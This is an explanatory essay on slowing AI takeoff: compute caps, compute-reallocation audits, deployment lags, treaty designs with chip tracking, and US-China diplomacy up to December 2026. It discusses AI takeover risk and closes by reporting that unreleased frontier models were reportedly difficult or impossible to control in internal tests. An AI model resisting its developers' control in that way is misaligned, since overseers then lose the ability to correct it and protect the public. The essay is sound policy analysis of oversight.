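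Steckler's slow-moving army is some protection here, as is any institution that still has staff who can do the work without AI. AI companies have adopted AI much faster. They might come to rely on it for research and security while the rest of the economy has barely changed, and competition would make it harder for any company to reduce that reliance.

All these losses can happen while AI is still worse than people at many things. A thief can steal a model that can't repair a lathe, and a model may be able to run its developer's security even if it can't run a mine. In the hypothetical timeline used to compare measures of takeoff, this kind of dependence ended the time humans had to respond 14 months before superintelligence. People could still have been operating every power station and chip factory in the world at that point.

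## How much delay a limit on compute would buy

While people still control the chips, a government can slow a takeoff by limiting the computing power companies use to improve AI, without switching anything off. The limit could apply to the size of each training run, the total number of chips, or the share of chips that companies devote to improving AI.

| Limit | What it slows | Main way around it |
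|---|---|---|
| Size of a single training run | The step that turns research into a more capable model | Better algorithms get more out of each permitted run |
| Total number of chips | Experiments, AI researchers, training and service to customers | Companies give research a larger share of the chips they have |
| Share of chips used to improve AI | Experiments, AI researchers and training, but not service to customers | Companies disguise research as something else |

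Final training runs use only about a tenth of an AI company's research and development compute, according to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, though that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. A cap on the size of training runs therefore has little direct effect on the search for better algorithms, except for ideas whose benefits appear only in large models. Reasoning, for example, would hardly have worked in a model the size of GPT-2.

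A halt to new data centres would hold back every use of AI, including ones that pose little risk, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. It would also take effect slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a model in which halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizons. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

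This model assumes that a shortage of chips, not a shortage of researchers, limits the search for algorithms, so it leaves out the software feedback loop. If so, freezing the number of chips would eventually nearly stop progress. If the loop can accelerate on the chips companies already own, a freeze would delay progress much less.

The third limit affects experiments, AI researchers and training at once, and felipecalerof considers it the closest thing to a speed brake. It is harder to enforce than a cap on training runs, because research involves many small jobs instead of one enormous one. But the amount of compute and its allocation are among the few features of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

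### The compute-reallocation proposal

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a detailed plan for limiting the share of chips used to improve AI. It proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

A company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and on what kind of chip. For research jobs, the log would also contain the code and data and identify any AI agent that started the job. The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Work that advances capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent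 auditor would check them.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for research that hardly advances capabilities. Most of the rest sits idle or runs classifiers that look for misuse. From January 2027, their plan would limit capability research to 15% of compute, and the remaining chips would serve customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

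The basic audit isn't strong enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have far more reason to cheat. In the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe several ways the figures could be wrong. Executives could lie, or their staff could hide work from them. A company could also do research on somebody else's chips or, without anyone deliberately lying, stretch its definitions until capability research counted as something else. They suggest legal liability for false reports and a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't advance capabilities.

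With further safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The limit would then have cut the share from 64% by a factor of about three, instead of more than four.

Larsen and Dean published the plan quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of it. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

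An earlier version tried to avoid classifying research. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of the safety research. A company that used that 25% for capability research would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. But publication would also discourage safety researchers from working with the company's secret production code, which could make their results less useful. The November plan avoids this problem but relies more on the auditor to tell one kind of research from another.

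### A rough check of the one-year estimate

A simple calculation also gives a delay of about a year, though it is only an illustration and doesn't reproduce Larsen and Dean's own model. Reducing capability research from 64% to 15% of compute cuts its compute by a factor of 4.3. If progress varies with the square root of compute, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, progress slows to a little under half its old speed, and 12 months' work takes about 25 months.

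The cap has to stay in force for all 25 months to gain the extra 13 months. If the government lifted it after one year, the company would have done almost six months' work, and the delay would be only about six months.

The result changes little with slightly different weights. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets 23 months from a formula in which progress varies with compute to the power of 0.45. It also argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive. After allowing for this, it attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, and concludes that the case for limiting R&D compute is stronger.

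A cap on compute slows progress more if chips are hard to replace with labour. With the substitution estimate from American factories and ten times today's research labour, the same 4.3-fold cut would slow progress about threefold. So the shortage of chips that might prevent an intelligence explosion would also make a cap more effective.

So far, the calculation has reduced only the compute for experiments, but AI researchers run on the capped chips too. If AI did all the research, the cap would cut both the number of researchers and the number of experiments to less than a quarter. Under Cobb–Douglas, progress would slow by the full factor of 4.3, and twelve months' work would take 51 months.

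A simulation gives a result between these two. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model and cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and training tenfold. Takeoff took about six times as long as when compute merely stopped growing, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The square-root rule would give 3.2.

Training accounts for much of the difference. A company with less compute for training needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If research effort varies with compute to the power a, the author's reasoning leads to

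slowdown = k<sup>(1 + a·r)/(1 + r)</sup>

where k is the size of the cut and r again measures the returns to software research. With a = 0.5, a tenfold cut slows progress 6.2-fold at r = 0.7, 5.6-fold at r = 1 and 4.6-fold at r = 2. A cap therefore slows a strong feedback loop less than a weak one.

The next table applies these slowdowns to the 4.3-fold cut. Its middle row assumes that the slowdown depends on the size of the cut in the same way as in the simulation.

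| Assumption | Slowdown | 6 months' work takes | 12 months' work takes | 24 months' work takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | 2.1 times | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| Median of the simulation | 3.1 times | 19 months | 37 months | 74 months |
| AI does all the research, on the capped chips | 4.3 times | 26 months | 51 months | 102 months |

The delay depends on how much work is left as much as on how strict the cap is. If a company is six months from an intelligence explosion when the cap begins, the cap adds only about six months under the square-root rule. If the company is two years away, the same cap adds more than two years.

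Larsen and Dean would cap research at a percentage of a company's compute, so the amount allowed grows as the company's total compute does. If that total doubles every year, 15% of it will match what the company used for research before the cap after about two years. The company would still do less research than it would without the cap, but more than the 4.3-fold cut might suggest.

### How better algorithms erode a training cap

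A fixed cap on the size of training runs gets weaker even if everyone obeys it, because better algorithms make each permitted run more productive. Suppose some dangerous ability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the cap allows with today's methods. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, they close that gap in ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
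|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 3 years |
| 50 times | 1.8 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is the tenfold row, and its 80% range runs from the first row to the last. It gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 five years before. The newer model scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, yet a cap set at GPT-3's level in 2020 would have permitted both.

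A real cap might last longer than the table suggests. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold gains each year would have made algorithms about a million times as efficient in that time. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this hard to believe, because the two designs are fairly similar. Part of the gain probably depended on ever larger training runs, which a cap would rule out. The experiments that compared transformers with older designs imply gains of only about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than eight years.

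A government could lower the cap every year to keep up, but it would soon be policing many more companies. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> after three years, well below what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A cap on R&D compute would instead target the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. If it halved the rate of improvement, the 1,000-fold gap would take six years to close instead of three. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, the gap would take 12.6 years to close instead of 6.3.

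A Californian bill shows how erosion can weaken even a limit on R&D compute. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December 2026. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research. But the bill exempts models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but fear that companies will do their research with smaller models. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat a larger one that is several months old. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

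### What happens when the cap ends

A cap can leave companies with an overhang, which is unused room for fast progress. Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for two years, while companies keep adding enough chips to triple that size each year. When the freeze ends, a company can start a run nine times as large that also uses two years of improvements in algorithms. If all of those gains carry over, two years of progress could arrive in the few months it takes to train one model.

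If this happened just before AI could do most AI research, the freeze would have postponed takeoff and then made it faster. People would have more time before the first clear signs and less time after them. In felipecalerof's view, this is the main problem with the six-month pause on large training runs that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap would lead to a burst of progress only if two conditions held. The cap would have to end suddenly, or companies would have to find a way around it. Companies would also have to be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old pace. They are unlikely to catch up fully because they learn from each training run. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations goes better if the company did one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. Under the cap, companies would also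 miss the revenue and research help that better models would have brought.

Little historical evidence supports the fear of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the war. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put them in cars, and the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend.

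The same article suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. For example, biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then resumed them under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff, who may not return immediately. And when a banned technology is a major source of demand for some input, as AI is for chips, that demand falls and the input's makers improve it more slowly.

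Most of these reasons apply less to compute reallocation than to a ban. AI companies would keep earning money from customers, so they would keep buying chips and paying researchers. When the cap ended, a company could move chips from customers back to research and have 4.3 times as much research compute overnight. That would only restore research's earlier share of its compute, but the company would also own more chips than when the cap began, and its researchers would have a backlog of ideas they had lacked the compute to test. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, if its sudden fall in pretraining loss came from applying two years of delayed research at once.

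A limit that rises gradually reduces the danger, because it releases the unused capacity a little at a time. It is also simpler to enforce, because breaking the rules becomes easier and more rewarding as the gap grows between what companies may do and what they could do. Felipecalerof recommends a tax on R&D compute below the cap, partly because companies will pay more as the compute becomes more useful, so the restriction loosens by itself. A cap that lasted five years might also create less overhang per year than a short one, because weaker demand would have time to slow the development of chips.

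### When a delay is worth most

A month of delay helps more when AI is already close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study models much like the ones they are worried about, and those models can help with the research. This holds even if AI does most of the safety research because, as Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, AI needs time to do it too. He lists overhang among the drawbacks of restraint but thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can help a great deal.

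A constant cap on the share of compute used for research does badly by this standard. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the time such a cap adds comes while AI is still relatively weak. Adding time late in the takeoff requires a limit that tightens as AI improves, or a different kind of rule.

One such rule is a deployment lag, which bars companies from using a model for AI research until some months after training. Suppose training takes three months and the lag is nine. Each new model then takes at least a year to produce a successor, so the company gets at most one round of self-improvement a year instead of four. The lag makes little difference while people do most of the research, but in a software explosion it would set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the compute cap in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*,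 but would ideally combine the two rules, because the cap slows progress at once and the lag continues to slow it later.

A government could also wait for evidence of danger before limiting compute. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance and moving compute to other uses only if companies cross them. This would avoid giving up the benefits of AI for a danger that might never appear. But a later cut would buy less time, because less work would remain to be slowed. A commenter on the tenfold-cut simulation modelled a 90% cut to the leading laboratory's compute together with an attack on the chip supply chain. This delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if the cut came early, but only six months if it came just before training would have finished.

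Waiting therefore makes each month of delay more valuable but leaves fewer months to gain. Lifland and colleagues worry that even SB 27's start date of April 2027 could be too late, because Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027. The bill wouldn't require independent checks of companies' compute figures until October 2028. A government waiting for clearer signs would need the logs, auditors and legal powers already in place to impose a cap within days.

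The value of the delay also depends on how people use the freed chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. When full-speed development had a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the takeoff reduced that chance to 51%. Also cutting capability research reduced it by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. But the model limits both how long any capability can be delayed and how much service customers can lose, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from a long slowdown.

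If Gan is right, a cap that moves most of the freed compute to customers could lose most of the benefit. Extra time near the dangerous stage also gives thieves longer to steal the weights, so felipecalerof warns that failing to use that time for useful work could leave people worse off than not slowing down.

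## Whether an international agreement on compute could be reached and kept

A cap on compute slows only the companies that a government can reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China paused, it estimates that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates date from November 2025 and are for reaching the existing frontier, not superintelligence. They help explain why people who want a delay of many years usually propose a treaty.

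Most of these proposals limit compute because it is the part of AI development that outsiders can find and count. Anyone can copy an algorithm or carry it across a border in their head, but chips are physical objects, and the advanced ones depend on a few companies such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and very hard to produce. Aguirre thinks chips are easier to control because manufacturers can build controls into them.

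Inspection could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. As *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out, governments may not sign an agreement without such checks, since neither side wants to obey a limit that the other can secretly ignore.

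### Three designs

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft agreement would stop its development until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and let anyone do smaller ones. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much compute. People could keep using existing models.

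The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore complete a training run without the required approval, but it would struggle to complete one that the agreement bans.

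The draft agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would make any fixed cap on compute less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways.

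The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a looser deal called Plan A. It tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training better models, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.

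In this scenario, countries stop at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in the mid-2030s and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The halt can last until that problem is solved. Life would still feel fast during the halt. In an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy roughly doubles every year, and countries hold growth to that rate with a tradable cap on compute, so a country can grow faster only by buying part of another's allowance.

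Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that Plan A needs two types of data centre. One would serve customers, and the connections between its chips would be so slow that training a model there would be extremely inefficient. The other would be for research and training, and everything done there would be published. Auditors from the United States, China and perhaps Singapore or Switzerland would work at the sites.

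If the deal collapses, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes a passage of the scenario in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia. Each country could quickly seize the other's sites, so each would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival have them.

Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the total compute used to train a model and another on how fast the finished model may run, with both limits built into the chips. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. A station could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second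 can't come from a chip more than 150 kilometres away. Several governments could share control by requiring a minimum number of them to sign each licence.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup> | A ceiling on capability that rises to top-expert level and stops there | Hard caps on training compute and on running speed |
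| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews with researchers | Joint audits of licensed data centres and publication of all research | Controls inside the chips, enforced through their makers |
| Response to violations | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption of the project | Negotiation, and destruction of the new data centres if the deal collapses | Withheld licences, backed by national law |

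Aguirre's second cap fills a gap in the MIRI draft, which mainly limits training. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt AI before anyone trained a model that could automate AI research, because once such a model exists, an agreement also has to control how people run it, which would require much more intrusive checks. By late 2026 AI was already doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic, so a treaty signed in 2027 might well need those checks from the start.

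Aguirre argues that today's chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his controls. But Scher and colleagues think that remote controls are at an early stage and that an owner could defeat them by not installing the new software. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips were.

### Whether both governments would want a deal

People often compare the AI race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, a government expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

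If the rival is racing, the government should race too, since winning lowers the risk of extinction and gives it a better future if people survive. If the rival holds back, and extinction is valued at 0 and the government's own victory at 1, racing is worth 0.5 on average. Holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a future in which nobody has won, so the government should hold back if it considers that future at least 56% as good as victory.

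Whether a government would rather hold back than race depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If it puts the chance of extinction at 5% when it races and 1% when neither side does, it would hold back only if it considered a future shared with its rival at least 96% as good as victory. Inspections can reassure a government that its rival is holding back, but they won't sway a leader who sees little danger in racing. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a leader would race whatever the other side did.

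China has an obvious reason to accept a deal because it is behind. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), so a deal that kept the two countries level would suit China well. But China may not feel threatened. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and might not believe that being eight months behind in AI models could ruin it. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming for AI that is useful throughout the economy, not for AGI.

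Kokotajlo responded to the critique by saying that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. A close race might help, because neither side could count on winning. But it would also remove the American advantage that is supposed to get China to negotiate.

For now, the United States would give up more than China. Plan A requires American companies to publish their methods, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up the American lead too. Carlsmith says this is hard to avoid because an international body has to see how a company built a new model before approving it. If some of the body's staff are Chinese, or might be working for China, American officials will assume that the company's secrets have leaked. A treaty with no procedure for approving new models would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith thinks governments would be less likely to adopt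 it. He also worries about democracies losing ground to authoritarian countries, a drawback he thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit.

Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence threatens its owner in a way nuclear weapons don't. A country's missiles are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He expects cooperation to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials planned together every day while the Soviets spied on the American bomb project. He and his co-authors still put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. Even if it happens, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%.

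Countries other than the two superpowers matter too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership of such countries could build frontier models. The MIRI draft would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and deny them chips and chipmaking equipment if they didn't. Plan A offers them data centres and a share of the wealth. Denying them chips is a strong threat because a country outside the agreement would find it very hard to replace ASML or TSMC, but it wouldn't affect the chips that country already owns.

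### Hidden chips

Smugglers have already evaded one system of controls on chips. According to Longterm Wiki, a June 2025 report by two American think tanks estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smuggling is happening.

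If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, even the lowest estimate of 10,000 would be enough to break the MIRI limit, since they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. Because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's total, Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down existing chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

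Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, since there are customer records and most of the chips are in enormous data centres. It assumes that each country hides the other 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Carlsmith's figures suggest that a hidden project could become a problem sooner. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The next table applies this to a project trying to match a leader that has stopped completely.

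| Hidden project's compute, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years | 4 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

The table gives the time to match a frozen frontier, while Plan A's decade is the time to an intelligence explosion. The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old rate, which a project with few chips for experiments probably couldn't manage alone. But under Plan A it could use the discoveries that every legal project would publish. Some of these discoveries would be useless without a very large number of chips, and how many of them would be is one of the main uncertainties in the plan.

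### Better algorithms and stolen models

Algorithmic progress is just as much of a problem for the MIRI draft. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, work that takes 16 chips today will take less than one chip in three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical. Progress could also come in a jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They conclude that a long halt can't work without restrictions on research.

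Carlsmith doubts that governments could enforce such restrictions on each other. A country can watch for new data centres from outside, but to be confident that no secret team is working on algorithms, it would need surveillance that he finds much scarier than chip inspections. He thinks a large coalition could stay reasonably sure for at least a few years that nobody was building world-ending AI, and perhaps for much longer, but not for decades. He also expects those first years to be the most valuable for safety research.

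One reader of *AI 2040* wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading new ideas, since a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another asked what would happen after that, because both governments would have the algorithm and could secretly run it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reply that there have rarely been sudden leaps to methods that need far less compute than frontier AI, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. This is some reassurance for a five-year halt, but much less for a thirty-year one, during which AI as good as top experts might be looking for such a leap.

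A hidden project could shorten the delay by stealing a model, without making any new discovery. In Plan A's default forecast, getting from TED-AI to superintelligence takes only two months when nobody slows down. A hidden project would need longer because it has few chips, but a stolen model would spare it years of work. Plan A therefore bans the release of frontier model weights, though it publishes the research behind them. It also keeps the data centres' outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices when they leave. The safety of the long halt at top-expert level depends on these measures, because the most dangerous models would sit in the data centres for years.

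Plan A's critic objects that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people do with AI, and that the protections for private use are thin. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls to the rules for drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14. The comparison is a good answer to worries about tracking chips, but a weaker one to worries about someone reading what runs on them. Kokotajlo said Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open weights.

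### What happens if the deal breaks down

Arms control agreements often end early. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Plan A predicts that a complete halt would fail in the same way, probably within a decade or so, and aims to solve alignment before that happens. It says that people who expect a deal to last, and who see little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on, should prefer the complete halt.

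Building AI under the deal makes a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, an extreme form of the overhang that any cap can leave. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast. If going from fully automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about five weeks with 2033's compute and less than four days with 2040's, although the time needed to train each model would prevent the four-day pace in practice.

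Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent an AI race, but it is less stable than the nuclear deterrence it imitates. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that there is no comparable signal for a forbidden intelligence explosion, so countries would have to rely on the opinions of experts, who often disagree. A country might also destroy the data centres for another reason, such as a conflict over Taiwan, or because its economy depended on them less than its rival's did.

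The critique also finds no procedure in the scenario for settling disputes before they get that far. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until China gives in. Trade agreements have panels for such cases, but it is hard to think of a tiebreaker that both countries would accept. Kokotajlo says he would welcome a better structure, and that even bargaining case by case would be better than the present situation.

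Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a country has broken the rules, but gives neither country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Friedman is right that the reason has to come from something else. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, that reason is fear of what AI would do to everyone, so an agreement might weaken if a few uneventful years made AI seem safe.

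Building fewer chips could reduce the damage if an agreement broke down. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested letting algorithms advance while restricting the supply of compute, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling the chips and their supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the AI they already use, and accepted the risk that a violator might move quickly.

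### Where things stood in early December 2026

There is no binding international limit on AI compute, but several people who could help create one have become more open to the idea since the summer.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Plan A had expected the leading companies to oppose any deal that would end their lead.

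Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a US law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

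Like any deployment lag, this wait would matter most in a fast takeoff. If a much stronger model arrived every three months, four rounds would take 20 to 24 months instead of 12. That delay of 8 to 12 months is at least as long as American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which is 6 to 8 months. American companies might still keep part of their lead, since Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that it would slow down too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, which reverses the order of events in *AI 2040*.

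David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge fits the plan's testing and paperwork better than its wait. Testing and paperwork can protect large companies from small rivals because they are expensive, but the wait would restrict the leading companies most, since it stops them from using their best models for research.

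China's public statements show growing concern about AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes Chan's April description of Chinese aims look less complete, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

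The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with official talks about military AI. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

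Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither side announced a limit on compute, a count of chips or a right to inspect data centres.

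Governments could prepare for a treaty before agreeing on one. IFP recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of Plan A's monitoring hardware at under $10 billion, and Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years to get ready. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the equipment might arrive too late. A deal made in the next few months would have to begin, as Plan A does, with inspectors counting chips and a temporary halt to new training.

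## Whether people would notice the window and use it well

Governments will probably not impose an emergency limit on AI until they believe that takeoff has begun, and the early signs are ambiguous. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of researchers who use AI to speed up their own work. Some observers see the start of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see an ordinary convenience, like using a spreadsheet instead of paper.

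### What outsiders can see

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

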